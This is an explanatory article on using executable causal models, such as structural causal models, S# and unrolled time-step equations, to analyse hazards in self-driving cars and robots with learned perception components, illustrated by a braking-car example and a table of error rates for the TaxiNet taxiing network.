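# Executable causal models in the safety analysis of cyber-physical systems with learned components

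## Hazards in machines that contain learned parts

An executable causal model is a set of cause-and-effect equations that a computer can run as a simulation. An engineer can change the model at a chosen point, run it again and compare the outcomes. Safety engineers use these models to find out how a machine could harm someone, what caused a particular accident, and what a design change would do. The machines are cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical processes, as in a self-driving car or a warehouse robot. Many now contain learned components, parts whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. These components make it harder to work out the right equations and to judge whether the results can be trusted.

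A pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a self-driving car on a city street. A camera behind the windscreen records many images a second. A neural network, which is a program with a very large number of adjustable numeric settings, turns each image into a list of boxes with labels such as "pedestrian" or "car". A training procedure adjusted these settings until the network's output mostly matched the labels people had given to a collection of images, without the developers ever writing down how to recognise a person. Another program, the planner, reads the list and chooses a speed. If the list includes a pedestrian in the car's path, the planner commands the brakes, and the car slows as fast as the tyres and the road surface allow. The next image shows the street from slightly further on. Engineers call this a closed loop, because what the car does changes what it senses next. If the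 network detects the pedestrian late, the car has less distance in which to stop, and later correct detections cannot restore it.

### Broken parts and parts that fall short

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss, such as an injury, in some worst-case surroundings. For the car, one hazard is that it approaches a person in its path too fast to stop in time. Under this definition, a worn brake pad is only a possible cause of a hazard. The pedestrian's decision to cross is not a hazard either, because Leveson and Thomas deliberately limit hazards to things the car's designers can control.

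The classical account of how a machine gets into such a state runs from fault to error to failure. Engineers still quote the definitions that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues gave in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state (including stored data and physical condition) that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Suppose the camera has a cracked solder joint. This fault can lie dormant for months until, one cold morning, the joint opens and half of an image is missing from memory, which is an error. The error goes no further if the software discards the damaged image and waits for the next, but if the car drives on without braking, it has failed. As the words "adjudged or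 hypothesized" imply, an investigator has to identify the fault by causal inference.

In a second case, the solder joint is intact but a low sun is behind the pedestrian. The camera performs to its data sheet and the network runs exactly as its developers built it, but the list of boxes omits the pedestrian and the car does not brake. The older automotive safety standard, ISO 26262, is little help here because it takes the intended function to be safe and deals with departures from it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448, addresses hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or shortfalls in a component's performance. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the surroundings that exposes the insufficiency, such as the glare in this case. The introduction to ISO 21448 names machine learning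 as an area where such causes are particularly relevant.

The two standards overlap more than their titles suggest. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults in outward-looking sensors, assigns a radar amplifier that has lost gain mainly to ISO 26262 and scattering by airborne particles to ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside belongs to both, and a calibration that has drifted with age could go under either. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered a kind of systematic fault, but keeps them separate because engineers need different measures against them. The distinction therefore seems useful for choosing remedies, but a causal model of the car has to include both kinds of cause, such as a failed solder joint and sunlight that interferes with a sensor.

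In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) analyse an example similar to the braking one. An automated vehicle passes a row of parked cars, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is to keep following the lane at a speed that leaves no time to slow down. The insufficiency is that the vehicle cannot predict what hidden pedestrians will do, which stems from a gap in the specification, since it never mentioned hidden areas. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. Nolte, Salem and colleagues use "hazard" for the potential injury, so usage of the term varies even among specialists.

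### Three methods and what they assume

Fault tree analysis works backwards from an unwanted outcome. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* (1981) presents it as a deductive method. The analyst writes the outcome at the top, such as "the car does not brake in time", and asks which events could produce it. Gates join the events. Any one event below an OR gate is enough to produce the event above it, while all the events below an AND gate must occur. The branches end in basic events that the analyst does not explain further, often with a probability attached to each. The method assumes that a basic event either happens or does not, and the simplest arithmetic assumes that basic events are independent.

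An example with invented numbers shows how much independence matters. A car has a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and overlooks a pedestrian only if both sensors do. There is fog 1% of the time. Each sensor misses one pedestrian in 10 in fog and one in 10,000 otherwise, which averages to about one in 900 over all weather. Multiplying the two averages gives a joint miss rate of about one in 830,000. But fog degrades both sensors at once, so the true rate is about one in 10,000, more than 80 times higher, even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather. An analyst can correct the fault tree by adding fog as a separate event, but only if they have thought of fog.

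In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces each failure forward to its effect on the whole machine. *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (Dobi, Gleirscher and colleagues, 2015) used an FMEA of a truck's drive train, in which a fault in the clutch or the generator while a gear is engaged leads to the hazard "unintended start". NASA relied on FMEA for years. According to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from quantitative risk analysis until the Challenger accident in 1986. FMEA assumes that somebody can list the ways a component fails. This is reasonable for a clutch, because wear and breakage take a limited number of forms.

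System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), described in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, does not assume that an accident requires something to fail. The analyst first names the losses and hazards, then draws the system as a set of control loops, with commands going down and feedback coming up. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, mistime it, end it too soon or hold it too long. For example, it is unsafe for the planner to withhold the brake command when a pedestrian is in the path, or to give it when the road ahead is clear and a lorry follows closely. Finally, the analyst looks for the causes of these unsafe actions. One common cause is an error in the process model, which is the controller's stored picture of the thing it controls. In the car, the process model is the list of boxes from the network.

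Leveson and Thomas argue for STPA using accidents in which every part met its requirements. The legs of the Mars Polar Lander produced spurious sensor signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected these signals but had not included them in the software requirements, so the software treated them as proof of landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas argue that fault trees and FMEA assume a system can be split into parts that behave the same alone as together and are not connected by feedback. A car with closed-loop braking meets neither condition. They also report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more, at lower cost. This claim deserves some caution because they advocate the method and cite presentations at STPA's own workshops as support, but their argument about feedback does not depend on it.

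STPA also assumes that the analyst can state the actual conditions that make a command unsafe and knows what information each controller needs. It is a worst-case method by design, so the analyst records an unsafe command regardless of how probable it is or whether a safeguard exists. Leveson and Thomas note that the control-loop diagram is not an executable model, although engineers can use the results of the analysis to build one.

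### A detector with no definition of "pedestrian"

All three methods get into difficulty at the same box in the diagram. Suppose the car meets a person in a wheelchair, or one who is carrying a large sheet of cardboard. Somebody can certainly write a requirement that the network shall report every person within a given distance. What nobody has written is the step from pixels to persons. In place of a rule there is a heap of labelled images, and how the network treats the cardboard depends on what was in the heap and on how training generalised from it. Nolte and colleagues take up a definition from another standard, ISO/PAS 8800, on which an AI model draws its inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". (Strictly this also admits some older expert systems, which nobody trained on data.)

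People can recognise a failure even when there is no rule to check against. If a person was in the road and the detector's list had no box for them, the service was incorrect, and Avižienis and colleagues allow for the case in which the specification itself was inadequate. The fault behind the failure is harder to identify. Dobi and colleagues observe that faults in ordinary software mostly come from a mistake somewhere between the requirements and the running program, including inappropriate requirements. An inspector can trace these steps. The detector has no such steps to trace, only training data and settings, none of which is wrong on its own.

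In a fault tree, "the network misses a pedestrian" is a poor basic event because it has no single probability. The chance of a miss varies with glare, distance and clothing. Images taken a fraction of a second apart are also nearly identical, so a miss in one makes a miss in the next more likely, and multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent makes the car look safer than it is. FMEA works a little better at first, because the output can be wrong in only a few ways: a missing box, a box where there is nothing, or a box in the wrong place. But this list doesn't show when each error will happen. Nolte and colleagues point out that a slight change in a network's input can change its output a great deal, so an engineer cannot safely assume that a network that handles some images correctly will also handle similar ones correctly.

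STPA handles learned components best because it doesn't require a hazard to begin with a component failure. An analyst can write "the list omits a pedestrian who is present" as a reason for a withheld brake command and derive a requirement from it. Whether a given design change would satisfy that requirement is a separate question. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) describes one such change for a learned lidar detector, in which the system discards any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold keeps more false detections from reaching the planner, but it also discards more true ones. This reduces needless braking but increases the risk of missing pedestrians, and the best threshold depends on the planner, the brakes and the traffic as much as on the network.

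Nolte and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty comes from the open world, in which developers cannot foresee every situation, and would affect a hand-written system just as much. Their example of a pedestrian between parked cars supports this, since no detector of any kind can locate a person whom the camera cannot see. Learning does, however, change the remedy. An engineer working with hand-written perception and planning can add a rule about hidden areas and read what it does. If these components are learned, the training set must contain labelled hidden areas, and the engineer then has to find out how this data affects the car's behaviour.

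### How often, and what would prevent it

Another way to assess the safety of driverless cars is to count their crashes on the road. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, did this for Waymo's driverless cars in four US cities between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, whereas human drivers leave many real crashes unreported. To make the counts comparable, the researchers read the narrative of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%).

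That is good evidence about how often these cars crash, but weaker evidence about crashes with pedestrians, because only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian. The estimated pedestrian crash rate is about a quarter of the human one, but the interval runs from 3% to 169% of the human rate, so the cars could be worse than people at the task in the example. The overall comparison may also be skewed, because nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, against 8% of the human ones. This suggests that the cars drove on a different mix of streets, and the researchers had no mileage figures by speed limit to correct for it. They excluded freeways, which the driverless cars did not use at the time. They also warn that a rate below the human one does not make a deployment "safe".

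Even a perfectly measured crash rate would not show whether a different detection threshold, or a lower speed past parked cars, would have prevented some of Waymo's 64 crashes, because the count is the same either way. Teoh and colleagues come closest to answering this when they judge, from the crash narratives, whether the automated vehicle was the primary contributor to each crash. For Waymo's driverless cars they answered no in 54 cases, yes in five and maybe in five. The researchers reached these causal judgments by reading the narratives and agreeing among themselves, and the judgments concern who contributed most rather than what would have prevented the crash. A car hit from behind may be blameless but may still have braked for a pedestrian who was not there, in which case a different detection threshold might have prevented the crash.

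To determine which change would prevent a crash, an engineer has to compare the car as it is with a car that differs in one respect, on the same street with the same pedestrian. Only one of these cases can be observed, so the engineer needs a model to simulate the other. The engineer will want to know how a failure spreads. For example, if the network misses the pedestrian in three consecutive images, does the car fail to brake, or does the fourth image arrive in time? The engineer will also want to know what a change would do, such as whether a more lenient threshold would make the hazard rarer across all the streets where the car drives. After an accident, the question is what would have happened that evening if the sun had been behind the car. Because the network in the model was learned from data rather than built from an understanding of pedestrians, the engineer has to ask each time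 whether the answer can be trusted.

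## What makes a model both causal and executable

A usable model of the car and the pedestrian takes only four lines. The pedestrian steps out when the gap G is 30 metres, and the car is travelling at a speed V of 15 metres per second (54 km/h). D is the detection delay, measured from the pedestrian's first step until the brakes take effect. B is the braking deceleration, which depends on the road's grip. S is the stopping distance, and C records whether there is a collision.

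- D := 0.4 s
- B := 7 m/s² on a dry road, 5 m/s² on a wet one
- S := V·D + V²/(2B)
- C := "collision" if S is greater than G, otherwise "no collision"

The sign := means the computer works out the right-hand side and assigns the result to the variable on the left. V·D is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and V²/(2B) is the distance it covers while braking to a stop. On a dry road, braking takes about 16.1 metres. That leaves 13.9 metres for the delay, which the car covers in 0.93 seconds, so any longer delay ends in a collision. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, the car stops after 22.1 metres, almost 8 metres short of the pedestrian.

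To see what a slow detector would do, an engineer replaces the first line with D := 1.2, leaves the other three lines unchanged and runs the program again. This change is usually written do(D = 1.2). The car now travels 18 metres before braking and needs 34.1 metres in all to stop, so it hits the pedestrian. It has only 12 metres in which to brake, and the same physics gives an impact speed of about 7.5 metres per second, half its initial speed.

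### What the equations have to be

Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, define a structural causal model by its parts. It has outside ("exogenous") variables, which the model takes as given, each with a probability distribution. It has inside ("endogenous") variables, each with a set of values it can take. It also has a structural equation for each inside variable, x_i = f_i(x, e), where x stands for the inside variables and e for the outside ones. The function f_i computes that variable from the others. In the car, G, V and the state of the road are outside variables, while D, B, S and C are inside variables.

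An intervention do(X_i = ξ) replaces the function f_i with the constant ξ and leaves all the other functions and the distributions of the outside variables unchanged. The causal graph has an arrow to each variable from everything its equation uses. The intervention removes the arrows into X_i and keeps the arrows out of it.

The definition requires the outside variables to be independent of one another. If rain both reduces grip and slows the detector, the modeller cannot represent this as a correlation between two outside variables and must instead make rain a variable in its own right, with arrows to both. Similarly, if the engineer had written 7 directly into the equation for S, there would be no variable to change when somebody asked about wet roads. Boeken and Mooij (2026), in *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations*, therefore advise modellers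 to turn any parameter they may want to alter into an inside variable.

The direction of an equation matters as much as its numbers. An accident investigator who finds 16.1 metres of skid marks can rearrange the braking formula to compute a speed of 15 metres per second. The calculation is valid, but the rearranged formula would be wrong as a structural equation, because lengthening the marks with black paint would not have made the car go faster. Boeken and Mooij observe that rewriting a system algebraically may preserve its solutions but change both its causal graph and the effects of interventions.

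Physical laws often don't determine which variable is the cause. In Ohm's law, an example from Kalinin's *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026), the voltage determines the current if the engineer connects a voltage source, but the current determines the voltage if the engineer connects a current source. Kalinin proposes storing such laws without an arrow and having each intervention name both the variable being set and the one that responds. Blom, Bongers and Mooij had already shown in *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) that structural causal models cannot give a complete causal account of systems at equilibrium, and built a more general kind of model from constraints. For the car, the modeller of a hydraulic brake line still has to decide whether the pump sets the pressure or the volume of fluid.

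Some interventions can be written in a model but not carried out in practice. The intervention do(S = 20) removes the collision in the model, but no one can shorten a stopping distance without changing speed, delay or deceleration. Boeken and Mooij give a chemical example in which setting both the inflow and the outflow of atoms can contradict the conservation of atoms. The engineer has to choose variables that represent things people can change separately, and the mathematics doesn't help with this choice.

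### Seeing, doing and looking back

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop this framework, sorts causal questions into three levels, which Kalinin summarises as association, intervention and counterfactual. An example with invented numbers shows why their answers differ. It rains in 20% of the car's encounters with pedestrians. The delay is usually 0.4 seconds, but 0.8 seconds in half of the wet encounters and one in 20 of the dry ones. The car stops in time on a wet road with the short delay (28.5 metres) and on a dry road with the long one (28.1 metres). It collides with the pedestrian only when the road is wet and the delay is long (34.5 metres).

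An engineer selects the logged encounters with a delay of 0.8 seconds. Out of every 100 logged encounters, 10 are wet and slow and 4 are dry and slow. Only the wet ones end in a collision, so the observed collision rate among slow encounters is 10 in 14, or 71%. The engineer then considers a cheaper processor that would make the delay 0.8 seconds every time. The processor does not change the weather, so under the intervention do(D = 0.8) the car would crash only when it rains, which is in 20% of encounters. Rain is a confounder here, a common cause of slow detection and weak braking, so using the observed rate to predict the effect of the processor would overestimate the collision rate by a factor of more than three.

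The third kind of question, the counterfactual, concerns a single crash. Suppose a car took 0.8 seconds to react and hit a pedestrian, and an engineer wants to know whether a delay of 0.6 seconds would have prevented the collision. Across all encounters, do(D = 0.6) leads to a collision only in the 20% with rain. But on a dry road this car would have stopped in time even with its 0.8-second delay, so the road must have been wet. On a wet road, a car with a 0.6-second delay still needs 31.5 metres to stop, so it would have hit the pedestrian anyway. To compute a counterfactual, the engineer first infers the circumstances from the record, then intervenes and reruns the model.

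Equations that correctly predict the effects of interventions can still give wrong answers to counterfactual questions. Bongers and colleagues borrow an example about a medical treatment, in which each patient has one outcome if treated and another if not. A trial can establish how each outcome is distributed, but not how the two are correlated within one person, because no one shows both. What would have happened to a particular untreated patient under treatment depends on this correlation. Two models can therefore predict the same results for every experiment but give different answers about how a particular accident would have unfolded under other conditions.

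### Bayesian networks, simulators and S#

A Bayesian network is also a graph with arrows, but each variable has a table of probabilities instead of an equation. The tables describe how often values occur together, and the arrows need not be causal. For example, one network could have an arrow from rain to slow detection, with a 20% chance of rain and a chance of slow detection for each kind of weather. Another could have the arrow reversed, with a 14% chance of slow detection and a 71% chance of rain when detection is slow. Both fit the logs equally well, but the second would wrongly predict that a slower processor causes more rain. If the modeller requires the arrows to be causal, the network can predict the effects of interventions. It still has no rule that determines how a particular encounter turned out, so it generally cannot be used to answer counterfactual questions.

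A physics simulator can have the opposite shortcoming. It runs, and may reproduce a braking car very well, but offers no sensible place to intervene. For example, a program might compute the final positions from the opening scene with one fitted formula. No part of that formula represents the detection delay, and if an engineer overwrote an intermediate value, the result would not correspond to any change in a real car. Another simulator might move the pedestrian along a recorded track. If the engineer slowed the car, the pedestrian would walk exactly as before, even though a real person might have hurried or stepped back.

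Executable safety models are much closer to executable causal models. *Design Time and Run Time Formal Safety Analysis using Executable Models* (Habermaier, 2017) presents S#, a modelling language built into the programming language C#. The engineer models the software, the hardware and the physical surroundings as components and adds the ways each can go wrong. A model checker, a program that explores every state the model can reach, then searches for minimal critical fault sets. These are combinations of faults that can lead to the hazard, but no longer can if any fault is removed. Habermaier counts environmental disturbances as faults, so "wet road and slow detection" would be such a set in the rainy version of the car example. For each set, the checker also produces a sample run showing how the hazard arises.

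S# executes the same program for simulation, visualisation and exhaustive search, so an engineer can watch the model that the checker explored. Many other tools translate a model into a second language before checking it, which can introduce errors. Switching on a fault in S# is in effect an intervention, and an S# model with well-chosen components could serve as an executable causal model.

The search shows only that a combination of faults can lead to the hazard in some run. It doesn't show how often that happens or whether a given crash would have happened on a dry road. It requires a finite number of reachable states, and its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of faults. Habermaier assumes that somebody has already identified the hazards and all the relevant faults, and stresses that the results are only as adequate as the model.

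### Holding a value fixed while a program runs

With four equations it is obvious which line to replace, but in a large program many lines may write to the same variable. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) defines intervention for any program. The altered program first sets the variable to the chosen value, then runs as usual but ignores every later attempt to write to that variable. The statement "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true at the end of every such run that finishes. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling, 2018) extends the idea to programs that make random choices.

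With structural equations, by contrast, the engineer changes an equation and looks for values that satisfy the whole set. Ibeling and Icard show that running a model and solving equations follow different logics. In their example, Bea and Cam would each help their neighbour Alf if he were in trouble, unless the other was already on the way. Each looks once, sees nobody and sets off, so both arrive. But if Bea is on the way from the start, Cam notices and stays at home. So if Alf were in trouble, both would come, but if Alf were in trouble and Bea were helping, Cam would not come.

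Structural equations satisfy a principle called composition: if a variable would have taken some value anyway, fixing it at that value changes nothing else. A car could violate this principle, though engineers tend to take it for granted. Suppose a car has an emergency braking system and a planner, and each checks once whether the other is braking before it acts. When a pedestrian appears, neither sees the other braking, so both brake. A tester then repeats the run but holds the emergency system's brake signal on from the start, which is the value it would have reached anyway. The planner finds that the car is already braking and does nothing, although it braked in the original run.

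Time labels remove the puzzle, as Ibeling and Icard acknowledge. The brake signals at the first and last instants become separate variables, and only the second would have been on anyway. They still do not require such labels, partly because people often have to work with programs whose inner workings they do not understand. For instance, an image generator asked for a cityscape may add a blue sky with clouds, but leave out the clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky. A weaker logic is sensible for reasoning about such programs. In safety analysis, it seems better to require the labels, because investigators often want to know the order of events in the last second before a crash.

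One of their proofs uses a program that can detect an intervention on itself. The program writes a new value to a variable, reads it back and, if the value has not changed, treats the variable as fixed from outside. This matters in practice because safety software often reads values back in this way to catch failing memory. If a simulation includes such checks, an intervention may trigger the error handling, and the engineer will see the effects of both the error handling and the value set by the intervention.

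### Unrolling the loop

Without time labels, each braking system's equation has it brake if there is a pedestrian and the other system is not braking. These equations have two solutions, one in which only the emergency system brakes and one in which only the planner does. Neither matches the run in which both brake. The problem arises because each signal depends on the other, and the closed loop between the car's brakes and its camera creates the same kind of circular dependency.

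The common remedy is to give every variable a separate copy for each time step. If a step lasts Δ seconds, v is the speed, g the gap and b the deceleration, the rules become:

- b(t) := 7 if the detector's list at time t contains the pedestrian, otherwise 0
- v(t + Δ) := v(t) − b(t)·Δ, but never less than 0
- g(t + Δ) := g(t) − v(t)·Δ

No arrow in the graph points back in time, so the graph has no cycles and a computer can calculate each step in turn. Kalinin argues that in physical systems where influences take time to travel, a cycle among variables at a single instant is an artefact of leaving time out of the model.

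The step length is now part of the model. With a delay of 0.9 seconds, the braking formula gives a stopping distance of 29.6 metres, and the car just stops in time. With 0.1-second steps, the unrolled model gives 30.3 metres and a collision, because the car keeps its old speed until the end of each step. With 0.01-second steps, it gives 29.6 metres again. Boeken and Mooij describe a related problem with recorded data. They treat measurements at intervals as a projection of a continuous process, and warn that the projection can distort both the inferred graph and the estimated effects.

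A full-time graph has a copy of every variable for every time step. For ten minutes of driving at ten steps a second, that is about 6,000 copies of each variable. A window graph includes only enough steps to cover the longest lag between a cause and its direct effect. For the three rules above, two steps are enough. The window is valid only if the same causal relations hold at every step, a property called causal stationarity. A summary graph has one node for each variable and shows no times.

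*The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (2025) criticises causal graphs that leave out time. In its example, an arrow runs from aspirin to headache and none runs back. The arrow represents the effect of taking aspirin on a later headache, but it is unclear whether the missing arrow also means that a headache has no effect on whether the person later takes aspirin, which would usually be false.

### Equations that go round in a circle

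Some models allow causal cycles but leave out time. In *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013) start from differential equations, which give the rate at which each variable changes, and set every rate to zero. Each variable then has an equilibrium equation, 0 = f_i(X), and an intervention that sets X_i to ξ_i replaces it with 0 = X_i − ξ_i. This suits a car climbing a long hill on cruise control, where throttle and speed depend on each other and eventually settle.

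Circular equations suit an emergency stop much less well. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) recommends them for equilibrium behaviour, or for measurements taken at intervals longer than the fastest feedback loop. Braking from 15 metres per second takes about two seconds, and any collision would happen before the car comes to rest. *Causal models for dynamical systems* (2020) also points out that Mooij and colleagues deliberately do not distinguish between interventions that lead to the same equilibrium. Gentle and hard braking both lead to a speed of zero, but gentle braking may not stop the car before it reaches a pedestrian.

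Without circles, a set of structural equations always has exactly one solution, because the computer can work through them in order. With circles there may be no solution or several, and Bongers and colleagues show that an intervention can make a solution disappear. One of their examples has three inside variables:

- x₁ = x₂ + e₁
- x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + e₂
- x₃ = −x₁ + e₃

The third equation cancels x₁ out of the second, so x₂ = e₂ + e₃, and the other variables follow from that. If an engineer sets x₃ to 1, x₁ no longer cancels, and the first two equations can both hold only if e₁ + e₂ = −1, which has probability zero. If the engineer also sets x₂ to 1, the equations have a solution again. Something similar can happen in a machine where one part restrains the others. If an engineer disconnects that part, the machine may have no resting state for the equations to describe.

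Even if circular equations have a unique solution, a process they describe may not settle there. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* mentions a second way to read such equations, as update rules that compute each variable's next value from the current values. If all three variables in the example above update together in this way, a small departure from the unique solution eventually alternates in sign and grows by about a third at every step.

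Theorists have responded by identifying classes of models without these problems. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) describes "simple" models, in which the equations for every subset of variables have a unique solution given the rest. Boeken and Mooij study differential equations with random disturbances and require, roughly, that feedback act through rates of change and not instantly, and that a small change in one variable change a rate only in proportion. Under these conditions, every intervention that sets variables has a well-defined result, and do(X = x) can affect only variables that a path of arrows from X reaches.

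A planner that applies the brakes fully when a detection score crosses a threshold does not meet the second condition, because a tiny change in the score takes the deceleration from 0 to 7 m/s². Its equations may still have a single solution, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Unrolling seems safer for a car with a learned detector and an on-off decision to brake, because each value then follows from earlier ones even where a rule has a jump.

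### Cars and robots among other agents

Howard and Kunze (2024) adapt structural causal models to cars and robots in *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Embodied Systems*. They avoid true cycles because many causal reasoning methods do not allow them. They also want to avoid unrolling a new graph for every question, since the graph grows with the period it covers and each "what if" question adds a branch.

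Their solution uses previous-time-step variables. To evaluate one, the program sets the model's clock back by one step, evaluates the variable's parent and sets the clock forward again. The current speed, for example, is the speed at the previous step plus the acceleration multiplied by the length of a step. As drawn, the graph contains a cycle from speed to previous speed and back, but each pass around it goes one step further into the past. The graph therefore stays the same size however long the drive is. Buffer variables store past values with their times, so the program can look them up instead of recomputing them.

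All of this depends on a clock that every equation can read. Howard and Kunze caution that such shared data could introduce causal links missing from the graph, so they restrict it to the current time and the step length.

Pedestrians and vehicles also come and go in traffic, so an equation that computes the nearest obstacle has a changing set of inputs. This changes the equation and breaks causal stationarity. Howard and Kunze build the set of inputs as a chain with one link for each agent. Two time switches make a link contribute an empty set before its agent arrives and after the agent is last seen. They prove that if the model is correct at each step as it happens, the latest version is also correct for all earlier steps, a property they call retrospective causal stationarity. This works well for an accident investigation, where the investigator already knows who was there, but is less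 useful for prediction because the chain has no link for a pedestrian who has not yet appeared.

The same kind of switch can join two histories, one that follows the original equations before a chosen moment and one that follows altered equations after it. A socket variable is an outside variable that a modeller can connect to another model's output and later disconnect. An engineer could use one to plug a model of a pedestrian into a model of the car.

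Howard and Kunze programmed two designs with these parts. In the first, for driving, a planner chooses a target lane and speed, a controller turns these into motor torque and steering, and a standard vehicle model computes the motion. In the second, service robots and people are points that repel each other, much as people keep their distance in a corridor. The equations come from established knowledge of mechanics, control and planning because Howard and Kunze doubt that data from such systems is always suitable for discovering them. They provide proofs and code, but no measurements of how closely either model matches real traffic or corridors.

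### A missed image and a worn brake

Once variables have time labels, an intervention needs a start and an end. Ibeling and Icard hold the chosen value for the whole run. In *A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time* (2024), an intervention continues from a given moment onward, and its effect is a function of time instead of a single number. Boeken and Mooij divide the run into intervals, so an experimenter can fix a variable in one interval and release it in the next. They simulate a network of bacterial genes that suppress one another in a ring. When they disable one gene throughout the run, a second becomes highly active and suppresses a third, but the network returns to its usual behaviour if they disable the gene only for the first half.

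Suppose the car's camera delivers ten images a second and the delay is normally 0.4 seconds. If an engineer removes the pedestrian from the list for one image just before braking would have begun, the car brakes a tenth of a second later and needs another 1.5 metres to stop. On a dry road, it can miss the pedestrian in three consecutive images and still stop with more than 3 metres to spare. After five, it stops with less than half a metre to spare, and after six it collides. On a wet road, two are enough to cause a collision. If the intervention removes the pedestrian from the list for every image, the car never brakes.

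*Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (Steele, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes interventions on a system's state from interventions on its dynamics, the rules by which the state changes. In one example, a treatment removes 60% of a tumour at a single moment. The tumour then grows back along the same curve and reaches the same final size, only later. A treatment that changed how fast the cells grow would change the curve. Steele and colleagues argue that ordinary causal graphs cannot distinguish transient effects from permanent ones.

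For the car, a missed image changes the state, while worn brake pads change the dynamics because they lengthen every later stop. Some cases fall in between. *Learning stable and predictive structures in kinetic systems* (2018) allows interventions that pull a variable towards a value without fixing it there, which could model a brake that drags slightly.

The terms "transient" and "lasting" do not apply as neatly to cars as to tumours, however. The tumour in the example can return to an equilibrium, but the car cannot recover the metres it has lost, and nothing in the model reverses a collision. A fault that clears after six images can therefore cause permanent harm, and a permanently worn brake may cause none if nobody steps into the road.

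## How a learned component is represented in the model

In the unrolled model, the car brakes whenever the detector's list contains the pedestrian, but no equation determines what the list contains. So far the engineer has had to specify by hand when the detector misses the pedestrian. To estimate how often the car would hit someone, the engineer needs to add an equation for the detector.

In one sense the equation for a learned component already exists, because a trained network is a fixed piece of arithmetic. Pai (2025) notes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that such a network always gives the same output for the same image. The sign detector in Pai's example also keeps no record of earlier images.

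The difficulty is that this equation takes pixels as its input, while the safety model has variables such as fog, distance and occlusion (how much of the pedestrian is hidden behind something else). Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, split the closed loop into four functions:

- Sensing: o = g(s, e), where s is the true state, e is the rest of the surroundings and o is the image
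- Perception: ŝ = h(o), where ŝ is the estimated state
- Control: u = π(ŝ), where u is the command
- Dynamics: the next state is f(s, u)

Engineers know π and f, and they can run the detector h. But nobody has an exact formula for g, which produces the image, because e includes everything else that affects the image, even the pattern on a pedestrian's coat. If two pedestrians stand 30 metres away in equally thick fog, the network may detect only one of them, so fog and distance alone don't determine the detector's output. An engineer has to either simulate the pixels or replace g and h together with probabilities for the detector's output.

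### Running the real network on simulated images

A simulator can draw the street as the camera would see it and pass the image to the real network. The network returns a list of detected objects, the planner acts on that list, the car moves, and the simulator draws the next image. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested automatic emergency braking this way in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, using the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA.

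The engineer can intervene on anything the simulator renders, including the height of the sun and the pedestrian's clothes, and can also alter the pixels directly. The simulated conditions determine how long the network's errors last. These errors include both misses and false detections, and the engineer does not have to list the kinds of error in advance.

The main drawback of simulating camera images is the computing required. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) note in *PEM* that a simulated camera has to produce images at the resolution and rate of the real one, and they judged that sensor simulation was not yet realistic enough. They also cite an experiment in which detectors did not transfer well between real and synthetic images. Simulated fog, for example, may lack the features of real fog that confuse the network, so a simulated run may not show how the network would respond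 to real fog.

### A table of error rates

A much cheaper option is a table that gives the probability of each output for each true state. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built one for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is pointing. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted the distances into five bands and the angles into three, then ran the network on 11,108 labelled images. For the angle, they obtained these probabilities:

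| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Overall, TaxiNet predicted the correct band for 62% of the positions and 70% of the headings. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that it handles left turns better because of where the camera is mounted.

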